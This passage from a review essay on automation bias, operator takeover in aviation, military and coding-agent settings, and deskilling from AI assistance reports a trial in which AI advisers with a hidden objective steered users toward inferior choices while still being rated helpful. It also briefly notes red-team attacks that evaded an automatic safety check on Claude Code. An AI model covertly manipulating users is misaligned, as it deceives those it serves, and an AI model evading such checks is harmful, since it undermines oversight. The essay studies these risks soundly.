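If both are shares of all answers, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. Right answers fell by 18 points and "I don't know" by 41, so more than two-thirds of the increase came from people who would otherwise have admitted ignorance. The usual scoring would not show this, because it classes a person's first answer as either right or wrong. The loss is serious because a nurse who knows that she doesn't know a dose will look it up, but she may not if a chatbot has given her a wrong number.

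Because the model was weak, the result shows more harm than a good model would cause. If people had adopted an accurate model's answers just as readily, they would have replaced most of those "I don't know" responses with right answers. The result is better evidence of how readily people give up "I don't know" than of how often current systems mislead them.

A better model can also do harm if someone gives it a bad aim. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options before and after talking to an AI adviser. The decisions were everyday ones, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each had four options, one of them designed to be the best. Some advisers were neutral, while others had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option.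 Advisers with the hidden objective multiplied the odds that people would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral ones, so user satisfaction is a poor test of whether an adviser serves its users. The participants also had no gauge to check the advice against, and the researchers' own judgment partly determined which option counted as best, especially in the emotional scenarios. The coin-flip trial avoids that problem because it needs no best option, but for the same reason it can't show that anyone ended up worse off.

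### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues mentioned earlier, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images for which the correct answers were known. They first worked alone, and two weeks later they estimated again with an AI prediction on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved their performance overall.

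*Stuck on Suggestions*, the published account, reports an automation bias rate of 7%, which matches the 38 of 560 estimates in which experts gave up a better assessment of their own. It compares this rate with a review of other medical fields, in which doctors gave up a right answer for bad advice in 6% to 11% of cases. The 7% is a share of all estimates, so it cannot be compared directly with the 65% in the flight experiment, which counted only occasions when the aid was wrong.

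The time limit did not make automation bias more frequent. But experts relied on the AI more when time was short, and when they replaced a good estimate with a bad one, their error was larger. Some earlier studies found that time pressure increased reliance on machines, while others found that it reduced it. A hurried person can save time either by accepting the advice or by not reading it.

The researchers also looked for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted mixture of the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The expert's first estimate had only slightly more weight than the AI's prediction, so an expert who first estimated 40% and then saw a prediction of 60% would end up close to 50%. The AI's weight increased under time pressure.

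Equal weights are weak evidence of a bias. Averaging two estimates is usually sensible if they are independent and about equally good, and *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research that recommends roughly that. It also cites a finding that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. By that standard, the pathologists used the AI better than most people use advice. Some of the apparent pull could have arisen without any influence from the AI, because an expert who looks at the same image again after two weeks may move closer to the truth, and so closer to an accurate prediction. The extra weight under time pressure is more worrying, because a deadline is no reason to think the AI is more likely to be right.

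### Whether the machine matters

Most of these experiments show that people follow advice from machines, but not whether they would follow a person just as readily. The cleanest way to test this is to keep the advice the same and change only its stated source. In a *PNAS Nexus* study, Goulas and colleagues (2026) had more than 1,300 teachers review identical grades labelled as human or AI.

Two experiments described earlier also varied the label. The AI label had more influence in Klingbeil and colleagues' trust game, but a well-tested human analyst had the most influence in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task. People don't seem to consistently trust advice more because it comes from a machine. Whether they do may matter little to an employer, because an agent that is only as persuasive as a colleague can still advise thousands of analysts at once.

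### Whether expertise protects

More experienced people often defer less to the machine when there is a right answer to find. In the pathology study, experts with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because they found it reassuring when its estimates matched their own. The study also cites earlier research in which less experienced physicians more often changed a diagnosis after a conflicting suggestion. Campagner and colleagues found the same among readers of heart tracings.

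In the coin-flip trial, research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网. The trial had 50 participants, all trained in the method, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. But there is also good reason to expect expertise to protect people less when both options are defensible. A pathologist's experience helps her see that a prediction of 60% doesn't fit the image. When neither option is a mistake, an expert has no error to find, and her expertise may only make her better at understanding the agent's argument.

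Experts can also miss mistakes they are qualified to find. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots simulated flights in which the automation failed. Holding pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" expected cues that had not been there. Like the analysts' justifications, these false memories are a reason not to rely on experts' own accounts of how they made a decision.

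A column in The Transmitter gives two more examples. In a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six is a small sample, but skilled readers have the most to lose if they search less carefully where the software has marked nothing. In the other study, estate agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience valued houses after seeing asking prices that the researchers had manipulated, and the prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students. The students mostly admitted this, but the agents said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

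How experts use an AI agent may matter more than their knowledge. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while taking a company's data-science hiring test with the same agent. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less as a result. Scoring the test by the amount completed would have ranked them below colleagues whose answers were wrong.

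## Can the operator step in fast enough?

The analysts in the coin-flip trial had time to think before they accepted the agent's suggestion, but many operators have to decide while the process they supervise keeps running. An aircraft keeps flying after its autopilot switches off, and a coding agent that has started deleting the wrong files may finish before the programmer has read its log.

To step in, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a response and carry it out. Delays at each step add up, but a mistake at an early step can do more harm than a delay, because an operator who has misunderstood the fault may quickly carry out the wrong response.

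### How monitoring slows each step

Noticing a problem is difficult when nothing happens for long periods. The half-hour limit on effective watching that Bainbridge cited comes from experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948), in which people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. An operator with a reliable machine may also turn to something else. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Tesla's then president, who had been absorbed in emails and calls while testing the company's Autopilot driving system: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently played a role.

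An operator who has only been watching takes longer to understand what is happening. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. In the classic experiment on it, by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, which then failed. Those who had left more of the decisions to the system understood the situation less well, and this was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the shift from working with information to passively receiving it. If they were right, a driver can watch the road the whole time and still be slow to take over.

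To choose a response, the operator must remember a procedure they may hardly ever have used. The French air accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) gives the example of a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. After initial training, an airline pilot is unlikely to come close to a stall more than a few times in a career. But the safety rules assume that the pilot will recognise the warning, believe it and recall the right action within a few seconds.

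Finally, the operator has to act. A driver may need to put down a phone and find the pedals, and a pilot may be out of practice at flying by hand.

### What takeover times measure

Researchers have timed these steps most thoroughly in automated cars, usually in simulators. They measure how long the driver takes to steer, brake or otherwise resume control after the car signals for a takeover. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies and found an average of a little under three seconds. Drivers were quicker when the situation was urgent, when the signal came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when using a handheld device.

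Designers have to worry most about slow drivers, and average takeover times hide them. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers to take over with no emergency ahead, and they took from about two seconds to about 26. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 90 metres in three seconds and nearly 800 in 26. Some of the slow drivers were probably taking their time, so the longest figures may overstate how long they would need in an emergency.

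A short takeover time can be misleading, because braking hard counts as a fast response whether or not the driver has checked for a lorry behind. Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. With less warning, drivers reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. In another simulator study, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed back control.

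Most of these experiments make the task easier than it is on the road, because the car detects the problem and alerts the driver. If the car doesn't detect the problem, the driver has to notice it without an alert.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The table is based on the BEA report.

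| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| First seconds | The co-pilot flying the aircraft pulls the nose up |
| 4 seconds | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| About 10 seconds | Both pilots remark on the loss of speed readings |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| Under 1 minute | The aircraft leaves the range of speeds and angles in which it can fly safely |
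| About 1 minute 30 seconds | The captain returns |
| About 2 minutes | The wings meet the air at about 40 degrees, and recovery is barely possible |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The co-pilot reacted almost at once and turned a minor fault into a serious one. The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61. If he had held the aircraft roughly level, the correct readings would have returned. The investigators attributed the force of his first movement to surprise and a lack of practice at high altitude, but they could not establish why he kept pulling.

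Bad design made the fault much harder to understand. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. The screen listed consequences instead, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the second stall warning and may have made that warning harder to pick out.

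The stall warning had a worse flaw. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then discarded its measurements of the wings' angle. So once the aircraft was deep in the stall, lowering the nose, the correct response, could set the warning off again. At least twice, the co-pilot seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up, which silenced it.

There may have been some automation bias too. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and came back several times, and at times it indicated that he should raise the nose. The investigators think it probably influenced him, although pilots are supposed to turn it off when airspeed is unreliable. But the stall warning, which called for the opposite response, was also automated, so he wasn't simply trusting a machine over his own judgement. He may have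 believed the common idea that this aircraft could not stall, which was true only while its normal protections were working, and they had switched off.

The co-pilots' training had not prepared them for any of this. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew what was coming. A few months earlier they had also rehearsed a loss of speed readings, but without the stream of messages they faced in the real event.

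Lack of time was a smaller cause than the others. The crew had nearly two minutes before recovery became almost impossible, although it became harder with every second. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning during the 54 seconds it sounded continuously. A longer warning would have helped only if something had also convinced them it was correct.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots were already flying by hand when the software intervened. The software, called MCAS, was designed to push the nose down if a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air too steeply. It relied on a single sensor, so one bad reading could set it off. Pilots could reverse the push with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed again five seconds later.

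This happened on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) gives the details. On the Lion Air flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered every push except the last few, which they only partly reversed, and all 189 people on board died.

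The Ethiopian crew appear to have used the right cutout switches, which disconnected the motor that MCAS was driving. But the aircraft's tail was still set to push the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before the crash the motor was working again, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. The pilots used it for two short corrections. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

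Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a failure within one second and react within another three, according to ThePrint. A different Lion Air crew had the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the first crash. They took three minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was happening and stop it, 55 times as long as Boeing had assumed. They landed safely because they kept reversing the pushes while they looked for the cause.

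Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but on a much easier problem. It made the tail surface move as MCAS would, but left out the faulty sensor that might cause this. In the real flights, the bad sensor also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline pilots therefore had several symptoms to explain rather than one, and these suggested different procedures.

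These crashes show little sign of automation bias, because both crews fought the software from the start. The main faults were a design that let one sensor trigger repeated commands and a safety assessment that relied on the pilots to cope. Training also failed the first crew, and Kahn and colleagues write that Boeing had not properly told pilots about the new software. The second crew is harder to judge, because regulators had issued instructions after the first crash. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, French investigators concluded that the Ethiopian crew's "inadequate actions" had played a role, and criticised the airline's training. The final Ethiopian report concentrated on Boeing.

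The Lion Air pilots had several minutes in total, but only about five seconds between one nose-down push and the next. Countering the pushes took attention they needed to find the cause.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system that can identify, select and fire at targets without a person's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

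Accounts differ on how far the decision to fire was automated. Breaking Defense, a military news site, reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time of the Tornado shootdown, firing unless a person stopped them. Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the incidents a person approved the shot. The British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry into the Tornado (2004) also describes the crew deciding to fire. Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The crew checked for a friendly identification signal, received none and fired in self-defence.

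The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had learned to fire early and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. A slower response would probably have been better in this case, but it would have been a terrible risk if the target had been a missile.

The Army then put its launchers on standby to keep people in control, but left the computer in automatic mode. When a sensor wrongly reported an incoming missile, an officer ordered the crew to "bring your launchers to ready". According to Breaking Defense, he wanted them to prepare to fire. Bringing the launchers to ready reconnected them to the computer, which fired at once and destroyed the F-18. The people involved did not understand what their own safety measure did, and this explains the second shootdown better than slow reactions or excessive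 trust.

Automation bias played a larger part in the Patriot cases than in either of the airline cases, but the Army had encouraged it. Kahn and colleagues describe training that relied on rote drills, and official guidance that made automatic engagement the default. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticised the system's displays and software. Breaking Defense reports that much of that software came from an older programme for stopping nuclear missiles. It made sense for that older system to lean towards firing, because almost anything on its radar would have been hostile and missing one target could have killed millions of people, whereas the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

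### What accidents leave out

Investigators study these cases because people died, so the cases can show how intervention fails but not how often. The BEA report offers some evidence from crews that lost their speed readings while cruising in similar aircraft and survived. Like the Air France crew, they did not use the emergency procedure, and most of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, but their aircraft stayed close to their flight paths. The Air France crew's failure to diagnose the problem was therefore fairly ordinary, and it differed from the other crews in climbing steeply.

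Flying has become far safer as cockpits have become more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of nearly 40, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes. Automation probably deserves some of the credit, but engines, weather forecasts and pilot training improved over the same years. The record can't show that pilots have become good at stepping in, since they may need to do it less often.

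### When there is too much to check

Operators can also run out of time because a machine gives them too many decisions to make. Reporters have raised this possibility about an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026.

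A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that figure does not show how long anyone spent on the school. Many teams may have worked at once, and planners may have chosen some targets long before. If the intelligence was out of date, extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for newer information.

Far more is known about people who supervise coding agents. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in an hour and each takes 20 seconds to check properly. Checking them all would take 67 minutes, so the programmer would fall behind even if they did nothing else.

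Claude Code, the agent in the coin-flip trial, used to ask for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Like the 95% acceptance rate in Spain's VioGén system, this rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

Anthropic therefore ran a test with clearly dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a dangerous command, although nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

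Fatigue explains only part of this. Testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 or more requests, but they refused only about 17% early in a session. A rest break might bring an operator back to 17%, which is still a very poor safeguard.

The testers may have been less careful than programmers working on their own projects, since they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was arguing for a new mode that asks users for permission less often. Its figures don't include how long people looked at each request, which would help distinguish those who read the command and misjudged it from those who never read it.

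Many users have already stopped checking. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that allowed some commands to run automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

### Designs that buy time

Better alerts are the most obvious remedy. In the driving studies, people responded faster to sounds and vibrations than to visual signals alone, and they made better decisions with two more seconds of warning. It is less clear that alerts keep people attentive over months of ordinary use. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts for inattentive drivers. Four months later, the regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers could ignore some of the new safety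 features.

A graded system starts with a mild alert and becomes more insistent as the danger grows. This gives the operator more time, but an early alert is also more likely to be false. Air France 447 shows the risk, since the BEA thinks the first brief stall warnings may have led the crew to doubt the later, continuous one.

When several alerts go off at once, the operator also needs to know which to deal with first. The NTSB recommended that American regulators develop standards for cockpit systems that point pilots to the most important action, and then require such systems. It based the recommendation on the accidents and on research into how people handle emergencies, and did not report a trial of the systems.

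Displays can also show what a machine is responding to and what it is about to do. The Air France crew would have known which procedure to use if a message had shown that the speed readings disagreed. Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested a similar idea with people who directed several unmanned vehicles and chose between plans that a software agent proposed. Participants chose better when the display included the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, and they took no longer. But they were comparing plans in a calm setting, which is easier than recovering from a failure.

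Designers of AI agents can ask people to check less often but review more each time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a sensible unit of work before showing the user all its changes together, and specifying in advance what it may do without asking. They don't test either proposal, but Anthropic's figures are somewhat encouraging. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. People do seem to engage with plans, although they may reject one because they want a different feature, not because they noticed a danger. Reviewing finished work is also safe only if the user can undo it, because the review comes too late to stop the agent from, for example, deleting a database.

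The remaining option is for the machine to act without waiting for a person. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2017) compared American cars that had different safety systems. Cars that only warned of a collision ahead had 27% fewer crashes into the back of another vehicle than cars without the system, and cars that also braked automatically had 50% fewer. Many drivers evidently didn't respond to the warning well enough or soon enough.

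In Anthropic's new mode for Claude Code, a second AI model similarly checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test, or 89%. The human testers caught only six of the 116 it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to just under 90%. On this evidence, having a person approve every command adds almost nothing to the automatic check.

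Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, built attacks to get past the automatic check, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then has to judge an unusual run of suspicious commands after a long time without judging any, which is the position Bainbridge described in 1983.

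Users of coding agents usually have more time to step in than pilots do. A flight crew has to work out what has gone wrong while the aircraft keeps flying, but an agent can usually pause before an irreversible step and wait, for an hour if necessary. The user still has to read the command carefully, and most of Anthropic's testers didn't.

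## Do people lose skill, or fail to gain it, when machines do the work?

Having time to step in helps only if the operator knows what to do. When a machine does the work, operators can lose the skill they had, or fail to gain it if the machine does the work while they are supposed to be learning.

Researchers can show that a doctor has lost skill only if they know how well she worked before the machine arrived. To show that a trainee has failed to gain skill, they have to compare him with a similar trainee who learned without the machine. Employers also need to know which problem they have, because an expert who has lost skill may only need practice, while someone who never learned needs teaching.

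### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. All had trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments, but only two still practised it even occasionally. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

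The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. While descending towards the airport on basic instruments, they left the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. They missed somewhat more speed and altitude targets than with the autopilot on, but the differences could have been due to chance. They had more trouble when they combined hand flying with automation. After an abandoned landing, pilots who steered by hand but kept some automatic aids missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 on basic instruments alone.

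They did much worse at keeping track of the flight without the computer.

| Task without the flight computer | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
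| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made none of these errors. The others could still work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were or what they had to do next.

Many also had trouble diagnosing faults. The experimenters secretly switched off the warnings that would normally identify a failed instrument. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. Later the experimenters made every airspeed reading wrong, a fault similar to the one on Air France 447. All but one pilot set off the stall warning. Half the pilots dealt with the problem after no more than two warnings, and the other half had between four and 13 warnings.

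Bainbridge expected manual control to suffer badly without practice, but these results suggest that it lasts better than she feared. They fit an older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), who trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft held up, but their memory for procedures had faded considerably.

Casner and colleagues tested their pilots only once, so they could not measure how far anyone had declined. Navigation is their best evidence of loss, because every pilot reported thorough training in it and none still practised it. The evidence is weaker for diagnosing faults. Three pilots did not report much early training in this skill, and those who practised it in refresher courses did no better than the rest, so some may never have been good at it. The test was also harder than a normal flight,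 because the co-pilot, who was working with the experimenters, offered no advice.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers think pilots may lose these skills when they stop following what the automation is doing. But they measured mind wandering in the same session as the errors, so a pilot who was tired or bored that day could have done badly on both, whatever his usual habits when flying.

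### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A Polish study has the earlier measurements that the pilot study lacked. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. They compared the adenoma detection rate in the three months before the software arrived with the rate in the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

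The centres switched the software on or off according to the date, so the doctors continued to do many examinations without it.

| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the software fell by six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most. Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to Scimex.

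But the study had no comparison centres without the software, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the fall. In one large change, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They examined 1,382 people in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture, and more than a third of all patients had no recorded reason for referral. The doctors may also have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they do most of their searching.

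The results with the software on add to the doubt. In trials, such software raises detection by about eight percentage points, yet these doctors found no more adenomas with it than they had without it a few months earlier. Either the loss of skill cancelled the software's whole benefit, or something else, perhaps different patients or a heavier workload, lowered detection throughout the second period, whether or not the software was on.

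Detection fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which may explain why these centres fell furthest, but not why detection fell at all four. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, and the doctors found eight cancers after the software arrived compared with six before. These numbers are small, but they show no sign that doctors were missing the most dangerous growths.

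Even if the software did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors still had the skill but used it less carefully. They might recover quickly if the centre removed the software permanently, but that would not help patients examined when it was only temporarily off.

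The Polish study also raises the possibility that trials have exaggerated this software's benefit. That would happen if a trial compared days with the software to days without it, and using it made doctors less careful on the days without. A large American study is less exposed to this problem because its comparison group worked at different facilities. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the health system for US veterans, and that the software raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. So patients probably benefit while the software is running. The result does not show how well the same doctors would do without it. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that more studies are needed to confirm the loss of skill.

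### The accounting firm that lost its software

Colonoscopy centres routinely count adenomas, so a decline in detection shows up in their records, but most offices don't measure what their staff could do without software. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European accounting firm that noticed its staff's loss of skill only when it took their software away.

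The software handled fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. Accountants have to work out how much value these lose each year, which was slow and confusing by hand because the country's rules for company accounts and for tax differed so much. From about 2008 the software calculated the figures and produced a report in the same format as the tax form. It was reliable. One accountant said, "There was no danger, because [it] worked," and questions from the tax office became rare.

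Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what happened next as a loop. Accountants who find a task burdensome can get better at it, which takes years, or hand it to software, which helps at once. When the software works well, they rely on it more and become complacent. At this firm they stopped following how it reached its figures, keeping up with the tax rules and checking its reports before sending them off. These activities had maintained their skill. As the skill faded, the task became harder to do by hand, which gave them another reason to rely on the software.

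Suppose a report takes a practised accountant four hours by hand and ten minutes with software. If her skill fades until the same report would take her ten hours by hand, the software saves her almost ten hours instead of almost four. She will think it has become more valuable, although it hasn't improved.

As precautions, the firm had one accountant take outside training and teach the others, and it used software that could explain its calculations. But one accountant recalled tuning out during the internal training because the software already did the thinking, and hardly anyone used the explanations. Because the reports were correct, neither the accountants nor their managers noticed the decline.

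In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system, mainly to make the firm's technology more uniform. They had not realised how much the accountants depended on the old software. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do that work in Excel and found they had forgotten how. The accountant who had trained the others left soon afterwards.

This case involves both losing skill and failing to gain it. One accountant had extensive experience with fixed assets before the software arrived. Two others joined at about the same time as the software and had never mastered the difficult cases, so they had less skill to lose. All three struggled when they lost the software, but only the experienced accountant could draw on earlier practice.

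The evidence comes from interviews, many of them held after the software was gone, and nobody had tested the accountants beforehand. Using a spreadsheet for a job that is tedious even for an expert may explain part of their difficulty. But several said independently that they no longer understood the work, and people seldom volunteer that to outsiders.

### Programmers learning a new library

Randomised trials have tested more directly whether AI keeps people from learning a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. They all had up to 35 minutes and could read instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

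The AI group scored 50% on average and programmers without AI scored 67%, according to Lenharo. (Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, but also as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%.) The gap was about three-quarters of the typical spread in scores (an effect size of 0.74). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average programmer without AI would have beaten about 77% of the AI group.

The AI group learned less and did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some participants spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. The group fell furthest behind on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, while those with AI typically ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think this extra practice at fixing errors explains much of the difference. That is plausible, but they did not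 plan that part of the analysis in advance.

They also watched the screen recordings and grouped the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
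| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. So the assistant did not seem to lower the scores of people who used it to understand the library. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with.

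These programmers knew nothing about Trio at the start, so they had no skill in it to lose. The AI group learned less from the same tasks, and learned to find errors least well of all. This matters most for people who will later have to check an AI's code.

### What happens when the AI disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied tasks that people already knew how to do. They recruited 1,222 Americans for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each experiment, half or slightly more of the participants could ask an AI assistant for answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more questions to do alone. Participants could skip any question without penalty, and the researchers used skipping as their measure of giving up.

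| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / no AI) | Effect size | Skipped (AI group / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but participants with the assistant could pass that test without knowing fractions. Altogether they excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak students remained in the AI group. In the second experiment they screened everyone with easy problems before introducing the AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

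In the second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for the group without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start, so prior ability doesn't obviously explain the difference. But as in the programming trial, people chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted quick answers may have cared less about the task.

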